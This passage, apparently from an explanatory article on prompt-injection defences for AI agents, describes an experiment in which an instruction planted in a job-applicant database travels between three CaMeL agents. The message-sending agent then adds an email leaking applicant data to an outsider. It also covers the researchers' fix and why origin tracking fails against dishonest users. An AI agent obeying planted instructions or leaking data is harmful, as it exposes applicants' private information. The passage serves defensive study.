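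Labels can also be lost when one agent passes text to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up three CaMeL agents and asked them to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The database contained an instruction to email the data to an outsider. The coordinating agent did not obey it, but pasted the summary into its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent's planner treated the whole request as coming from its user and added the email. The researchers' fix is to pass instructions and data between agents separately, with an interpreter that rejects any instruction containing tool output. This stopped every attack in their tests, but reduced the share of harmless tasks GPT-5.5 completed from 73.2% to 66.0%.

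CaMeL and FIDES assume that the user is honest. If a customer types a stranger's order number into a shop's chatbot, the number is labelled "trusted" because it came from the user, and the lookup runs. Tracking origins would not have protected the shop's other customers or the owners of the stolen Instagram accounts.
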